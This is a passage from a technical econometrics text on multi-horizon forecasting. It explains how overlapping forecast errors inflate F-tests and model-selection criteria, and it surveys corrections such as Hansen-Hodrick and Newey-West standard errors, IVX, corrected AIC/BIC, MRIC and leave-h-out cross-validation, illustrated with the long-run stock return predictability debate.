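In one of their simulations, Hsu and colleagues set θ1 to 0.15 and θ2 to 0.5. Suppose that w(t) explains 10 percent of the variance of y one period ahead and that there are 100 observations. The λ for adding w(t−1) is then zero at h = 1 and about 2.3 at h = 2. The average F at h = 2 is about 3.3, which is high enough for AIC to add w(t−1) but not for the 5% test or BIC to do so. If the forecaster can use only one predictor, w(t−1) is the better choice at h = 2, because it explains 3 percent of the variance and w(t) explains less than 1 percent.

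Simulations by Hsu and colleagues also show how much the loss of accuracy from a wrong choice can depend on the horizon. In the simulations, y depends equally on w and on another variable, z, which follows a first-order autoregression. The forecaster has to choose one of the two, so the candidate models aren't nested. They set the persistence of z so that both variables explain the same share of y two periods ahead. In two of the four versions, z was the better predictor at h = 2 because its coefficient was easier to estimate, while w was better at h = 3.

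With 200 observations, choosing w at h = 2 in those two versions would raise the MSFE by about 0.004 or 0.005, which is trivial for a series with a variance of 3. Choosing z at h = 3 would raise it by 0.29 or 0.45. A forecaster who can make the comparison at only one of these horizons should make it at h = 3.

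## Correcting the F-test when forecast errors overlap

Suppose the roof tile manufacturer forecasts its total sales over the next three months and makes a new forecast every month. If a storm closes building sites in March, sales fall short of the forecasts for January to March, February to April and March to May. The same storm caused all three misses, even though they look separate.

Let u(t) be the unpredictable part of sales in month t. The errors of two successive forecasts are

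u(t+1) + u(t+2) + u(t+3)

u(t+2) + u(t+3) + u(t+4)

If each three-month forecast error is the sum of three monthly shocks, errors one month apart share two shocks, errors two months apart share one, and errors three months apart share none. If the shocks are also independent and equally variable, the correlations are 2/3, 1/3 and zero. Such a series is called a moving average of order 2. For a horizon of h periods, the order is h − 1.

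Errors can also overlap when the target is the value in period h alone. If sales follow a first-order autoregression with coefficient α, the three-month error is u(t+3) + αu(t+2) + α²u(t+1), because part of each earlier shock remains in the third month.

### How much the overlap inflates F

The F-test uses the ordinary formula for the sampling variance of a coefficient, which assumes that the errors are uncorrelated. For a useless predictor x, measured from its mean, the error in the estimated coefficient is the sum of the products x(t)e(t+h), divided by the sum of x(t)². The ordinary formula adds up the variances of these products and ignores the correlations between them.

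If x has an autocorrelation of ρ from one period to the next and is unrelated to the shocks, two products j periods apart have a correlation of ρ^j (1 − j/h) when the target is cumulated. The first part comes from the predictor and the second from the shared shocks. Each pair counts twice in the variance of the sum, so the true variance is larger than the ordinary one by the overlap factor:

1 + 2 × the sum of ρ^j (1 − j/h) for j = 1 to h − 1

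For the three-month total with ρ = 0.8, this is 1 + 2 × (0.8 × 2/3 + 0.64 × 1/3), or about 2.5. Hansen derives the same expression while showing that overlap makes the AIC penalty too small.

The table gives the overlap factor and how often an ordinary 5% test would select a useless predictor. These rates are large-sample calculations from the formula.

| Autocorrelation of the predictor (ρ) | h = 2 | h = 4 | h = 12 |
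|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 (5%) | 1.0 (5%) | 1.0 (5%) |
| 0.5 | 1.5 (11%) | 2.1 (17%) | 2.7 (23%) |
| 0.8 | 1.8 (14%) | 3.1 (27%) | 5.9 (42%) |
| 0.95 | 1.95 (16%) | 3.8 (31%) | 9.9 (53%) |

Overlap causes no problem in the first row because each shock shared by overlapping errors is paired with unrelated values of the predictor, so its effects cancel out. When the predictor hardly changes, the same shock is paired with nearly the same value h times, so the factor approaches h as ρ approaches 1.

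The simplest correction is to divide F by the overlap factor. If unemployment has a quarterly autocorrelation of 0.95, F for inflation over the next four quarters must exceed about 15, rather than 3.94, to be significant at the 5% level. With several added predictors, this correction works only if they are all about equally persistent.

The correction can reverse a result. In the earlier example, a weak predictor explained 3% of the variance one period ahead and had a signal strength of 6.6 for the four-period total. Overlap raises the average F to about 9.7, high enough for all three methods to include the predictor. The correction divides this by 3.1, which leaves an average of about 3.1, below the 5% critical value. The predictor still improves the forecast on average, but 100 observations are usually too few to show it.

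Hjalmarsson showed in 2011 that with a very persistent predictor, a forecaster can divide the t statistic by the square root of h, or equivalently divide F by h. The scaled test is too strict when the predictor is less persistent. In simulations by Kostakis, Magdalinos and Stamatogiannis (*Taking Stock of Long-Horizon Predictability Tests*, 2022), a 5% test scaled this way rejected only 0.6% of the time with ρ = 0.95 and h = 50.

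### Estimating the correct standard error

The overlap factor depends on assumptions about the predictor and the shocks. A more general approach is to estimate the correlations from the data. Lars Hansen and Robert Hodrick introduced a way to do this in 1980, in a study of exchange rates. *Uncovering Bias in Uncovered Interest Parity Tests* (2024) explains that forecast errors overlap in such studies because researchers observe exchange rates more often than forward contracts mature.

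An alternative was generalized least squares, which transforms the data to remove the correlation between errors. According to *A New Test for Market Efficiency* (2022), Hansen and Hodrick pointed out that this method requires predictors unrelated to the errors at every date, a condition that past inflation violates.

Hansen and Hodrick kept the least squares coefficients but changed the standard errors. The forecaster multiplies each residual by the predictor's value at the date of the forecast, then estimates the covariances between products up to h − 1 periods apart. The corrected sampling variance is the variance of the products plus twice the sum of these covariances. To test several predictors together, the forecaster uses a Wald statistic instead of F.

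With this method, the estimated variance can be negative, which makes the test impossible to compute. The method also relies on the correlation ending after h − 1 periods, which may not happen if both models omit relevant lags.

In 1987 Whitney Newey and Kenneth West solved the first problem by giving more distant covariances less weight. With M lags, the covariance at lag j gets a weight of 1 − j/(M + 1), and the estimated variance can't be negative. However, the method by design underestimates the correlation caused by overlap.

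The test's rejection rate depends on the choice of M, often called the bandwidth. With ρ = 0.8 and h = 4, the correct overlap factor is 3.1. Using M = 3, the lag at which the overlap ends, gives an estimated factor of only 2.3 even in a very large sample, and a 5% test rejects about 9% of the time. With M = 8, the estimated factor is 2.7 and the rejection rate is about 6.5%. More lags reduce this bias but make the standard error noisier, because the forecaster must estimate more covariances from the same data.

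### Rearranging or thinning the data

Another option is to test a reversed regression, whose one-month errors don't overlap. The usual regression for the three-month total has y(t+1) + y(t+2) + y(t+3) on the left and x(t) on the right. The reversed regression has y(t+1) on the left and x(t) + x(t−1) + x(t−2) on the right. Both pair sales with the predictor's values one, two and three months earlier, so if the coefficient is zero in one regression, it is zero in the other.

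Narasimhan Jegadeesh used this regression in 1991 and Hodrick in 1992. Hodrick also developed a standard error for the original long-horizon coefficient that avoids estimating the covariances between overlapping errors. Its usual form assumes that nothing predicts the target, an assumption that suits stock returns better than inflation. The rearrangement works only for cumulated targets.

Reversing the regression can worsen a different problem, the finite-sample bias in the estimated coefficient that arises when the predictor's shocks are correlated with the target's. *Biases in Long-Horizon Predictive Regressions* (Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson, 2020) examines this bias for five-year returns in monthly data. After adjusting for the different scale of the coefficients, the bias was 25 percent larger in the reversed regression than in the usual one when ρ was 0.99, and twice as large when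 ρ was 0.90.

A forecaster can also keep only every h-th observation, so that no two targets overlap, and use the ordinary F-test. *Skewness Dispersion and Stock Market Returns* (2026) includes this among three procedures for testing a predictor of stock returns over 1 to 12 months. But with 100 months of data and a 12-month target, only eight observations remain. If ρ is 0.8, the overlapping data contain about as much information as 17 independent observations (100 divided by 5.9), so keeping only eight loses about half of it.

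Using separate periods instead of overlapping ones loses little when the predictor is very persistent, because the overlapping data contain little extra information. With 50 years of monthly data, a five-year target and a monthly autocorrelation of 0.99, the overlap factor is about 50. The 600 overlapping observations are then worth about 12 independent ones, compared with 10 from separate five-year periods.

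The result from non-overlapping periods can depend on the starting month, so Pesaran and colleagues propose using every starting point. For a two-period target, they run one regression on the odd-numbered observations and another on the even-numbered ones, then pool the two estimates of each coefficient. The errors don't overlap within either regression, but they are correlated across the two, and the pooling has to allow for that correlation.

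### Simulating the critical value

A bootstrap can account for overlap without a formula for how it affects the test. The forecaster creates thousands of artificial datasets in which the added predictor is useless but the targets overlap as in the real data, then calculates the test statistic in each. The 5% critical value is the value that the statistic exceeds in 5% of these datasets.

*The Reconfiguration Premium* (2026), a study of the premium investors pay for protection against volatility, uses artificial data to compute critical values. The target in these data follows an autoregression with two lags, fitted to the real series. Shocks to the target and the predictor come from the real data in pairs, which preserves the correlation between simultaneous shocks, but their order is random, so the predictor contains no information about the future. The resulting 95 percent critical values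 for t statistics with Newey–West standard errors ranged from 2.13 to 2.73 across horizons, compared with the usual 1.96.

The method's accuracy depends on the model that generates the artificial data. If the forecaster underestimates the predictor's persistence, the artificial data will contain too little of the distortion and the critical value will be too low. Random reordering of the residuals also removes any tendency for volatile periods to cluster. A wild bootstrap can preserve this pattern by leaving each residual at its own date and multiplying it by a random number. *Transformed regression-based long-horizon predictability tests* (Demetrescu, Rodrigues and Taylor, 2022) describes a test by Xu that uses a wild bootstrap and derives the long-horizon coefficient from a one-period regression.

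### Why corrected tests still reject too often

Kostakis and colleagues compared several of these tests on artificial data with 1,000 observations and a useless predictor. The predictor's shocks are unrelated to the target's in the first four rows of the table and have a correlation of −0.99 with them in the last four. The entries show how often each 5% test rejected the true null hypothesis.

| ρ | h | Ordinary | Newey–West | Hansen–Hodrick | Hodrick | IVX |
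|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 4.7% | 4.8% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 4.9% |
| 0.95 | 10 | 49.8% | 10.7% | 6.4% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 69.2% | 13.8% | 12.8% | 5.2% | 4.6% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 72.6% | 15.8% | 20.5% | 5.7% | 4.4% |
| 0.995 | 1 | 11.9% | 12.1% | 12.2% | 11.9% | 5.7% |
| 0.995 | 10 | 66.8% | 22.7% | 14.9% | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| 0.995 | 50 | 85.6% | 33.4% | 27.8% | 13.2% | 4.8% |
| 0.995 | 100 | 90.0% | 43.4% | 44.1% | 15.2% | 4.1% |

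The ordinary F-test rejects at almost exactly the rates the overlap factor predicts. For ρ = 0.95, the predicted rates are 50 percent at h = 10 and 69 percent at h = 50.

The Newey–West and Hansen–Hodrick tests become less reliable as h becomes a larger share of the sample. At h = 100, 1,000 observations contain only ten non-overlapping periods, so the estimated standard error is very noisy. When it is too small, the t statistic is too large, and the critical value of 1.96 is not adjusted for this. The standard error is also too small on average. Residuals from a regression with a constant must sum to zero, so a long run of positive residuals must be offset by negative ones elsewhere, which makes the errors look less correlated than they are.

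In the last four rows, the estimated coefficient is biased even at h = 1, a separate problem that a better standard error can't fix. This happens with the dividend-price ratio, a common predictor of stock returns, because a jump in prices raises the current return and lowers the ratio at the same time.

The IVX test in the last column deals with both problems. It uses a filtered version of the predictor, whose persistence the researcher controls, as an instrument, a stand-in that helps estimate the original predictor's coefficient. Demetrescu and colleagues note that this makes the test less able to detect weak effects when the predictor is very persistent. They developed a related test that also allows volatility to change over time.

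In some simulations in *Serial-Dependence and Persistence Robust Inference in Predictive Regressions* (2025), IVX's rejection rate under a true null hypothesis fell toward zero, so it would probably miss many real effects in those settings too. *Robust Cauchy-Based Methods for Predictive Regressions* (2025) warns that persistent volatility and extreme observations can also distort standard tests of return predictability.

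Newer "fixed-smoothing" methods keep a Newey–West type of standard error but use a higher critical value to allow for the noise in that estimate, which makes it safer to include many lags. *ForeComp* (2026), which presents a software package for comparing forecasts, uses a bandwidth of 1.3 times the square root of the number of forecasts. With 200 forecasts, the bandwidth is 19 after rounding up, and the 5% critical value for t rises from 1.96 to about 2.25. Another method in the package estimates the variance from a fixed number, B, of smooth waves and takes the critical value from a t distribution with B degrees of freedom. If B is 14, the critical value is 2.14.

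These methods help most when the correlation is moderate. *Inference Optimal Long Run Variance Estimation with Lugsail Kernels* (2026) reports false-rejection rates for four versions of a 5% test when the errors follow a first-order autoregression. With an autocorrelation of 0.5, the rates were 7.3 to 8.7 percent with 200 observations and 5.5 to 6.1 percent with 500. At 0.9, they were 15.7 to 21.8 percent with 200 observations and 9.7 to 11.8 percent with 500. Successive errors for ten-period totals also have a correlation of 0.9, but the correlation disappears after nine periods.

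### The dispute over long-run stock returns

Much of this research comes from a dispute over whether investors can predict stock returns. In 1988 Eugene Fama and Kenneth French regressed returns over horizons of one month to four years on the dividend yield, which is dividends divided by the share price. The coefficients and R² rose with the horizon, and many economists concluded that returns are hard to predict over a month but much easier over several years.

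In *The Myth of Long-Horizon Predictability*, Jacob Boudoukh, Matthew Richardson and Robert Whitelaw showed that a useless predictor produces the same pattern. They simulated 75 years of annual data 100,000 times, with a predictor as persistent as the dividend yield but no predictability. Here are their results next to the actual estimates for 1926 to 2004:

| Horizon in years | Actual coefficient | Ratio to the one-year coefficient | Average ratio with no predictability |
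|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.131 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.257 | 1.96 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 2.98 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 0.461 | 3.53 | 3.59 |
| 5 | 0.521 | 3.99 | 4.32 |

The pattern arises because one unusually good year for stocks is part of five overlapping five-year returns. The dividend yield barely changes over those five starting dates, so the good year affects the five-year coefficient almost five times as much as the one-year coefficient. In 66 percent of the simulations, the coefficients rose or fell steadily across all five horizons. If the five estimates had been independent, this would have happened less than 2 percent of the time.

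Boudoukh, Richardson and Whitelaw therefore tested all five horizons together, allowing for the correlation between the estimates. None of the standard predictors, including the dividend yield, was significant at the 10% level with simulated critical values. Two newer predictors did pass the joint test: the net payout yield, which adjusts dividends for share repurchases and new issues, and the share of equity in new corporate financing.

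Hjalmarsson reached a similar conclusion mathematically in *Interpreting Long-Horizon Estimates in Predictive Regressions*. In large samples with no predictability, the long-horizon estimate depends only on the short-horizon estimate and the horizon length, and it rises with both.

In 2008, John Cochrane defended the view that returns are predictable with evidence from outside these regressions. When prices are high relative to dividends, either returns must later be low or dividends must grow quickly, unless prices keep rising relative to dividends forever. Cochrane found that the dividend yield didn't predict dividend growth, and concluded that it must predict returns. Overlapping errors don't undermine this argument, but later research has found that dividend growth is somewhat predictable.

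In 2011 Cochrane also emphasized that the long-horizon coefficients are economically large, whatever the problems with their standard errors. Boudoukh, Israel and Richardson responded with a formula for the bias caused by correlated shocks. Using their estimates for 1947 to 2009, they calculated a bias of about 0.005 in the one-month coefficient and 0.31 in the five-year coefficient. After subtracting the bias, they found small coefficients at every horizon up to five years.

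In their simulations with 25 years of monthly data and a monthly autocorrelation of 0.95, a useless predictor had an average R² of 29.6 percent for five-year returns. With 100 years of data, the average was 7.3 percent.

The choice of standard error can determine the conclusion. The table shows the t statistics that Kostakis and colleagues calculated for the dividend-price ratio as a predictor of US stock market returns from 1927 to 2017. The IVX column shows the square root of their IVX statistic, which puts it on the same scale as the t statistics.

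| Horizon in months | Newey–West | Hansen–Hodrick | Hodrick | IVX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.89 | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| 12 | 1.75 | 1.47 | 1.42 | 1.75 |
| 36 | 2.57 | 2.48 | 1.69 | 1.71 |
| 60 | 3.40 | 3.42 | 1.85 | 1.60 |

The ratio is significant at the 1% level for five-year returns with Newey–West or Hansen–Hodrick standard errors, but it isn't significant at the 5% level at any horizon with the other two methods.

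Other predictors did better. The ratio of earnings to prices was significant in the IVX test at 1 and 12 months but not at longer horizons. The term spread, the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates, was significant at all four horizons. The evidence is therefore against the claim that predictability becomes clearer at long horizons, but it doesn't rule out predictability altogether.

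Kostakis and colleagues also found that tests with accurate rejection rates detect real effects less often as the horizon lengthens. In their simulations, the predictor affects returns one period ahead, so the one-period regression already contains the relevant evidence. But a test at h = 1 can't detect the effect of a predictor that works with a delay, such as building permits in the roof tile example, so the manufacturer needs a corrected test at h = 2.

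## Correcting AIC and BIC for longer horizons

Overlapping errors affect AIC and BIC much as they affect the F-test. For each coefficient, both criteria apply a fixed penalty that assumes independent errors, so they select too many predictors at longer horizons. A larger penalty corrects this, and the right size depends on the horizon and on how persistent the added predictors are.

### Where the larger penalty comes from

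AIC's penalty of 2 per coefficient corrects for the gap between a model's average squared residual and its MSFE. For one-period forecasts, this gap is about 2kσ²/n. Hansen derives the gap for any horizon in a paper on multi-step selection.

An h-step forecast misses for two reasons. The target contains a new error with variance σ², and the forecaster uses estimated coefficients instead of the true ones. If V is the average squared effect of the estimation error, then

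MSFE = σ² + V

The residuals in the estimation sample are the true errors minus the same kind of estimation effect. Squaring and averaging them gives σ² + V again, but also a cross term, because least squares chooses the coefficients partly to match the errors in that sample:

expected SSR/n = σ² + V − 2G/n

Here G is the expected sum, over all observations, of each error times the estimation effect for that observation. Subtracting one equation from the other eliminates V:

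MSFE = expected SSR/n + 2G/n

For a single predictor x, measured from its mean, G is the expected square of the sum of the products x(t)e(t+h), divided by the sum of x(t)². With independent errors it equals σ². With overlapping errors, it equals σ² times the overlap factor from the discussion of the F-test. For a model with k coefficients, Hansen writes G as σ²B, which gives

MSFE = expected SSR/n + 2σ²B/n

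B acts as an effective number of coefficients and equals k for one-period forecasts with a constant error variance. At longer horizons, it depends on the long-run variance of the products x(t)e(t+h), which includes the same covariances as the Hansen–Hodrick standard error. If the predictors are equally persistent and the target is cumulated over the horizon, B equals k times the overlap factor and approaches kh as the predictors' autocorrelation ρ approaches 1.

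Suppose there are 100 observations, the error variance is 1, and the target is a four-period total. Adding a useless predictor with ρ = 0.8 lowers the average squared residual by about 0.031 and raises the MSFE by about 0.031. The gap between the two therefore widens by about 0.062, but AIC corrects for only 0.02 of it.

Hansen marked the paper as preliminary and described its proofs as sketches. One step treats the latest predictor values, used to make the forecast, as typical of the whole sample, and Hansen notes that this needs a more careful justification. Hsu and colleagues have since fully proved part of the result, showing that under stated conditions, estimating the coefficients adds about σ²B/n to the MSFE. This holds even for a misspecified model, because two extra terms from the misspecification cancel out.

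### The right penalty at each horizon

When a forecaster compares nested models, the penalties for the shared coefficients cancel, leaving only the penalty for the added predictors. That penalty depends on the persistence of the part of those predictors that the smaller model's predictors don't explain.

The table shows the penalty AIC would need to be an accurate guide to the MSFE for one added predictor with ρ = 0.8 and a cumulated target. It also shows how often the ordinary AIC and BIC would add the predictor if it were useless. These are large-sample calculations, with BIC's penalty set for 100 observations.

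| Periods in the total (h) | Right penalty | AIC's penalty | BIC's penalty | AIC adds a useless predictor | BIC adds a useless predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2 | 4.6 | 16% | 3% |
| 2 | 3.6 | 2 | 4.6 | 29% | 11% |
| 3 | 5.0 | 2 | 4.6 | 37% | 17% |
| 4 | 6.2 | 2 | 4.6 | 42% | 22% |
| 12 | 11.8 | 2 | 4.6 | 56% | 38% |

With the right penalty, the criterion would add a useless predictor 16 percent of the time at every horizon.

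BIC's penalty is close to the right one at h = 3, so BIC may well choose better forecasting models than AIC at medium horizons. This is a coincidence, because BIC's penalty depends on the sample size, not on overlap. With 1,000 observations the penalty is 6.9, which is about right for a horizon between h = 4 and h = 5. BIC outperforming AIC on three-month totals therefore doesn't show that the true model is small. At h = 12, both penalties are far too small.

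The right penalty depends on the predictor's persistence as much as on the horizon. For a predictor with ρ = 0.5, it is 4.1 at h = 4 and 5.3 at h = 12. With ρ = 0.95, it is 7.5 at h = 4 and 19.8 at h = 12. If the predictor has no persistence, AIC's penalty of 2 is right at every horizon.

The correction can also be very small when the target is the value in period h alone. In the earlier example of a fading signal, most of each forecast error is fresh noise, so the right penalty at h = 4 is about 2.2 rather than 6.2.

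### Two modified versions of AIC

Pesaran and colleagues derive the same kind of correction and turn it into two criteria. Both replace the number of coefficients in AIC with an estimate of B:

modified AIC = n ln(SSR/n) + 2B

The simpler version assumes that errors j periods apart have a correlation of 1 − j/h, as they do when the target is the sum of h independent shocks. The forecaster then needs only the predictors. In matrix form,

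B = tr[(X'X)⁻¹ X'SX]

where X contains the predictor values, with one row per observation, and tr means the sum of the diagonal entries. S is a square table with 1 on its diagonal, 1 − 1/h next to the diagonal, 1 − 2/h one place further out, and zeros from h places onward. For a single predictor measured from its mean, this is the overlap factor, with the predictor's sample autocorrelations in place of the powers of ρ. The roof tile manufacturer could calculate it in a spreadsheet.

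This version is stable because the forecaster doesn't have to estimate the correlation of the errors, but the assumed correlation may be wrong. In the fading-signal example, the penalty would be about 6.2 instead of the correct 2.2. The likelihood ratio statistic there averages about 3.8 at h = 4, so the modified AIC would usually drop a predictor that improves the forecast.

The other version estimates the correlation from the residuals:

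B = tr[(σ̂²X'X/n)⁻¹ Ω̂]

Here σ̂² is the average squared residual and Ω̂ is the Newey–West estimate of the long-run variance. Pesaran and colleagues set the bandwidth to the smaller of h and the cube root of the sample size. With 100 observations, the cube root is 4.6, so the estimate includes only about four lags even at h = 12. For the predictor with ρ = 0.8, the average penalty would be about 4.9 at h = 4, where the correct value is 6.2, and about 6.5 at h = 12, where the correct value is 11.8. The criterion is better than ordinary AIC but still too lenient, especially at long horizons.

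With one added predictor, there is a shortcut that uses standard regression output. The right penalty is

2 × (corrected standard error / ordinary standard error)²

where both standard errors are for the added coefficient in the larger model. If the ordinary standard error is 0.10 and the corrected one is 0.194, the penalty is about 7.5. In large samples, the corrected AIC therefore adds the predictor when its corrected t statistic, squared, is greater than 2. This is the same threshold that AIC uses for F at h = 1.

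Suppose a forecaster predicts inflation over the next four quarters from 100 observations. The added predictor is unemployment, with ρ = 0.95, and the SSRs are 110 for the smaller model and 100 for the larger one. The likelihood ratio statistic is 100 ln(1.1), or 9.5. Ordinary AIC favors the larger model by 7.5 points, and ordinary BIC favors it by 4.9. With the corrected AIC penalty of 7.5, the larger model's lead shrinks to 2.0. The F statistic of 9.7 is well below the corrected 5% critical value of about 15. Including unemployment is still the better guess for forecasting, but the evidence is much weaker than the ordinary scores suggest.

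Forecasters can keep the standard AIC and BIC penalties by using Pesaran and colleagues' method of pooling h non-overlapping regressions, described for the F-test. If they estimate the regressions as a system, the system's likelihood accounts for the overlap. The parameters that describe the error correlation don't need a penalty, because every model at a given horizon has the same number of them.

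Not every "multistep" criterion corrects for overlap. In *Information criteria for multistep ahead predictions*, Yano and Komaki (2015) derive one for predicting many new observations at once, but assume that all the observations are independent.

### Leave-h-out cross-validation

Hansen recommends avoiding explicit penalties. In ordinary leave-one-out cross-validation, the forecaster removes one observation, estimates the model on the rest, predicts the removed value, and repeats this for every observation. The average squared error estimates the MSFE. In large samples, choosing models this way is equivalent to using AIC when the errors are independent and have equal variance.

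Removing one observation isn't enough when errors overlap, because the neighboring targets contain most of the same shocks. The estimated coefficients already reflect those shocks, so the prediction looks more accurate than a real forecast would be.

Leave-h-out cross-validation removes the neighbors as well:

1. For each date t, drop the observations from t − h + 1 to t + h − 1.
2. Estimate the model on the remaining observations.
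3. Predict the target for date t and square the error.
4. Average the squared errors over all dates, and choose the model with the lower average.

The forecaster drops 2h − 1 observations at a time, which is seven at h = 4 and 23 at h = 12, and fewer near the ends of the sample. Hansen's paper gives the number as 2h + 1, but it lists only 2h − 1 dates.

Omitting observations in cross-validation recreates a gap that exists in actual forecasting. *Forecasting with factor-augmented regression* (Cheng and Hansen, 2015) points out that when a forecaster predicts h periods ahead, the latest target available for estimation shares no periods with the one being forecast.

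The forecaster doesn't have to run a new regression for every date. For a single predictor measured from its mean, the prediction error is approximately

residual(t) + x(t) × [sum of x(j) × residual(j) over the omitted dates] / [sum of x(j)² over the remaining dates]

The method works because squaring this formula and averaging over all dates produces the products of each x(t) × residual(t) with its neighbors up to h − 1 periods away. These are the covariances that make up B, so the average squared error already contains the correct penalty of about 2σ²B/n, and the forecaster doesn't have to calculate it. The method also allows for error variances that differ between observations.

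Hansen tested the method on simulated samples of 50 observations. In one experiment, the target was four periods ahead. The larger model had a constant and seven predictors, which had an autocorrelation of 0.9 and no predictive power. The smaller model set all eight coefficients to zero. Hansen varied the size of the true constant and compared choosing one model with averaging the two, using either leave-one-out or leave-four-out cross-validation. Averaging with leave-four-out weights had the lowest MSFE for every value of the constant, by a substantial margin.

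Hansen's formula shows why overlap matters so much in this experiment. B is about 29, so estimating the larger model adds roughly 0.57 to an error variance of 1. An ordinary penalty is based on a B of 8, which would add only 0.16.

In the other experiments, the data followed a first-order autoregression, and the larger model used a constant and several lags to forecast 4, 8 or 12 periods ahead. Averaging with leave-h-out weights had the lowest MSFE in nearly every case, the exception being highly persistent series at h = 4. Its advantage over leave-one-out methods was large when the horizon was long and the series was highly persistent.

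The simulations in Cheng and Hansen's published study used 100 observations and a longer list of nested models. In one case with h = 8 and strongly correlated errors, averaging with leave-h-out weights gave an MSFE 20 percent below that of the largest model. It was also:

- about 10 percent lower than choosing one model by BIC or cross-validation
- 7 percent lower than averaging with BIC weights
- 3 percent lower than averaging with the Mallows criterion, a close relative of AIC, with its ordinary penalty.

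Averaging therefore mattered more than correcting the penalty. BIC performed similarly to cross-validation in choosing a single model, which fits the earlier calculation that BIC's larger penalty can partly make up for overlap.

The gains were smaller in real data. Cheng and Hansen forecast 143 quarterly US economic series, using models with different numbers of factors, which are summary variables extracted from a large set of series. They estimated each model on a moving window of 100 quarters. The table shows the median root mean squared error relative to a model with five factors:

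| Averaging weights | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-h-out | 1.003 | 0.992 | 0.985 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.003 | 0.996 | 0.994 |
| Mallows, ordinary penalty | 1.009 | 1.004 | 1.007 |

The two forms of cross-validation are identical at h = 1. At h = 4, leaving out the neighbors lowered the median error by about 1 percent.

Cheng and Hansen proved that leave-h-out cross-validation estimates the MSFE without bias in large samples, but they did not prove that it selects the best model or weights. An unbiased estimate can still be noisy, so when the horizon is a large share of the sample, noise can easily change which of two closely matched models has the lower estimated MSFE.

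The proof also requires stationary data, meaning that its statistical properties don't change over time. *Multistep Forecast Averaging with Stochastic and Deterministic Trends* (2023) explains that the usual link between in-sample error and forecast error doesn't hold for series with trends or permanent shocks. It instead proposes choosing the averaging weights by accumulated prediction errors, which are the summed squared errors of simulated forecasts. This method is valid for both stationary and nonstationary series.

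### Correcting BIC

One could replace n in BIC with the effective number of independent observations. For a four-period total and a predictor with ρ = 0.8, 100 overlapping observations contain about as much information as 32 independent ones (100/3.1).

Changing only the penalty makes things worse. It falls from ln 100, or 4.6, to ln 32, or 3.5, when it should rise. The misfit term also has to change, because it treats the improvement in fit as coming from 100 independent observations. Using the effective sample size, m, in both places gives

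m ln(SSR/n) + k ln m

Multiplying this criterion by the overlap factor, n/m, makes it comparable with the ordinary one. The misfit term returns to n ln(SSR/n), and the penalty per coefficient becomes the overlap factor times ln m. At h = 4 the penalty is 3.1 × 3.5, or about 10.8.

The reasoning behind the original BIC penalty also supports this version. Overlap increases the coefficient's standard error, so a wider range of values fits the data well. It also makes a given drop in the SSR weaker evidence. But Schwarz's derivation covered only independent observations, so the result is only a rough guide. The effective sample size also depends on a predictor's persistence, so no single m is right for added predictors that differ in persistence.

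Hsu and colleagues' misspecification-resistant information criterion (MRIC) provides a more formal alternative:

MRIC = SSR/n + (C/n) × L

L is an estimate of σ²B. Let R be the average of x(t)x(t)', and let C(s) be the average of x(t)x(t+s)' times the product of the two residuals, for observations s periods apart. Then

L = tr[R⁻¹C(0)] + 2 × the sum of tr[R⁻¹C(s)] for s = 1 to h − 1

This follows the formula in their Theorem 2.1. A later equation in the manuscript leaves out the 2 and starts the sum at s = 0, which would double-count the first term and give too little weight to the others.

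The multiplier C determines how strict the criterion is. Setting it to 2 would give Hansen's correction for AIC. Hsu and colleagues instead require C to grow faster than the square root of n, so that the criterion can choose reliably between models that aren't nested. If C is n to the power 0.6, it is 15.8 with 100 observations. The penalty for the predictor with ρ = 0.8 at h = 4 is then 49, so a weak predictor would have almost no chance of being selected.

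For nested models with the same error variance at the true coefficients, C has only to grow without limit. Setting it to ln n turns MRIC into a version of BIC with a correction for overlap. The table compares the penalties for one added predictor with ρ = 0.8, a cumulated target and 100 observations, all on the scale of n ln(SSR/n):

| Version of BIC | h = 1 | h = 4 | h = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
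| Effective sample size in the penalty only | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| Effective sample size in both parts | 4.6 | 10.8 | 16.7 |
| MRIC with C = ln n | 4.6 | 14.3 | 27.2 |

The last two versions are both consistent, since their penalties grow with ln n, but they can disagree in small samples. In the inflation example, unemployment's higher persistence raises their penalties at h = 4 to 12.3 and 17.3, both above the likelihood ratio statistic of 9.5. The corrected BIC therefore leaves unemployment out, while the corrected AIC includes it, just as the ordinary criteria disagreed at h = 1. After correcting for overlap, the forecaster must still choose between forecasting well and finding the true model.

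MRIC has a larger advantage when the models aren't nested. In Hsu and colleagues' simulations, the predictors w and z fit equally well two periods ahead, but z's coefficient was sometimes easier to estimate. In those cases, MRIC penalizes z less and selects it in large samples, while AIC and BIC penalize both models equally and so choose between them more or less at random. For the same reason, a smaller model can add more estimation noise than a larger one. At h = 4, one predictor with ρ = 0.95 adds as much estimation noise to the forecast of a cumulated target as nearly four predictors with no persistence.

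*A multivariate extension of the Misspecification-Resistant Information Criterion* (Díaz Rubio, Giannerini and Goracci, 2022) extends MRIC to several targets with a single predictor. It gives an example with misspecified models in which MRIC selects the best forecasting model and AIC and BIC don't.

Like the Hansen–Hodrick variance estimate, MRIC's estimate of L can be negative, which would turn the penalty for adding a predictor into a reward. This is most likely when h is large relative to the sample. The version of B that uses only the predictor's autocorrelations is a sensible check, provided the target is cumulated.

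Another approach is to choose the size of the penalty from the data. Caron Parte, Dedecker and Michel (2026), in *Choosing the penalty in nonparametric regression*, study curves made of polynomial pieces. If the correlation between errors fades quickly enough, the penalty can stay proportional to the number of pieces, as with independent errors, but the constant of proportionality depends on the correlation. They set this constant with an algorithm that varies it and detects a sudden jump in the size of the selected model. Overlapping errors satisfy their condition because the correlation ends after h − 1 periods. But the algorithm needs a long list of models of different sizes, so it can't be used to compare a single nested pair.

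### When ordinary AIC still works

A serious objection to all these corrections is that a criterion closely related to AIC can be efficient without a larger penalty at longer horizons. *Asymptotically Efficient Autoregressive Model Selection for Multistep Prediction* (Bhansali, 1996) shows this for direct h-step forecasts from autoregressions, with lags selected separately for each horizon. *On efficient AR spectral estimation for long-range predictions* (2005) reports a similar result for AIC itself, judging each selected autoregression by how accurately it estimates the strength of the series' cycles.

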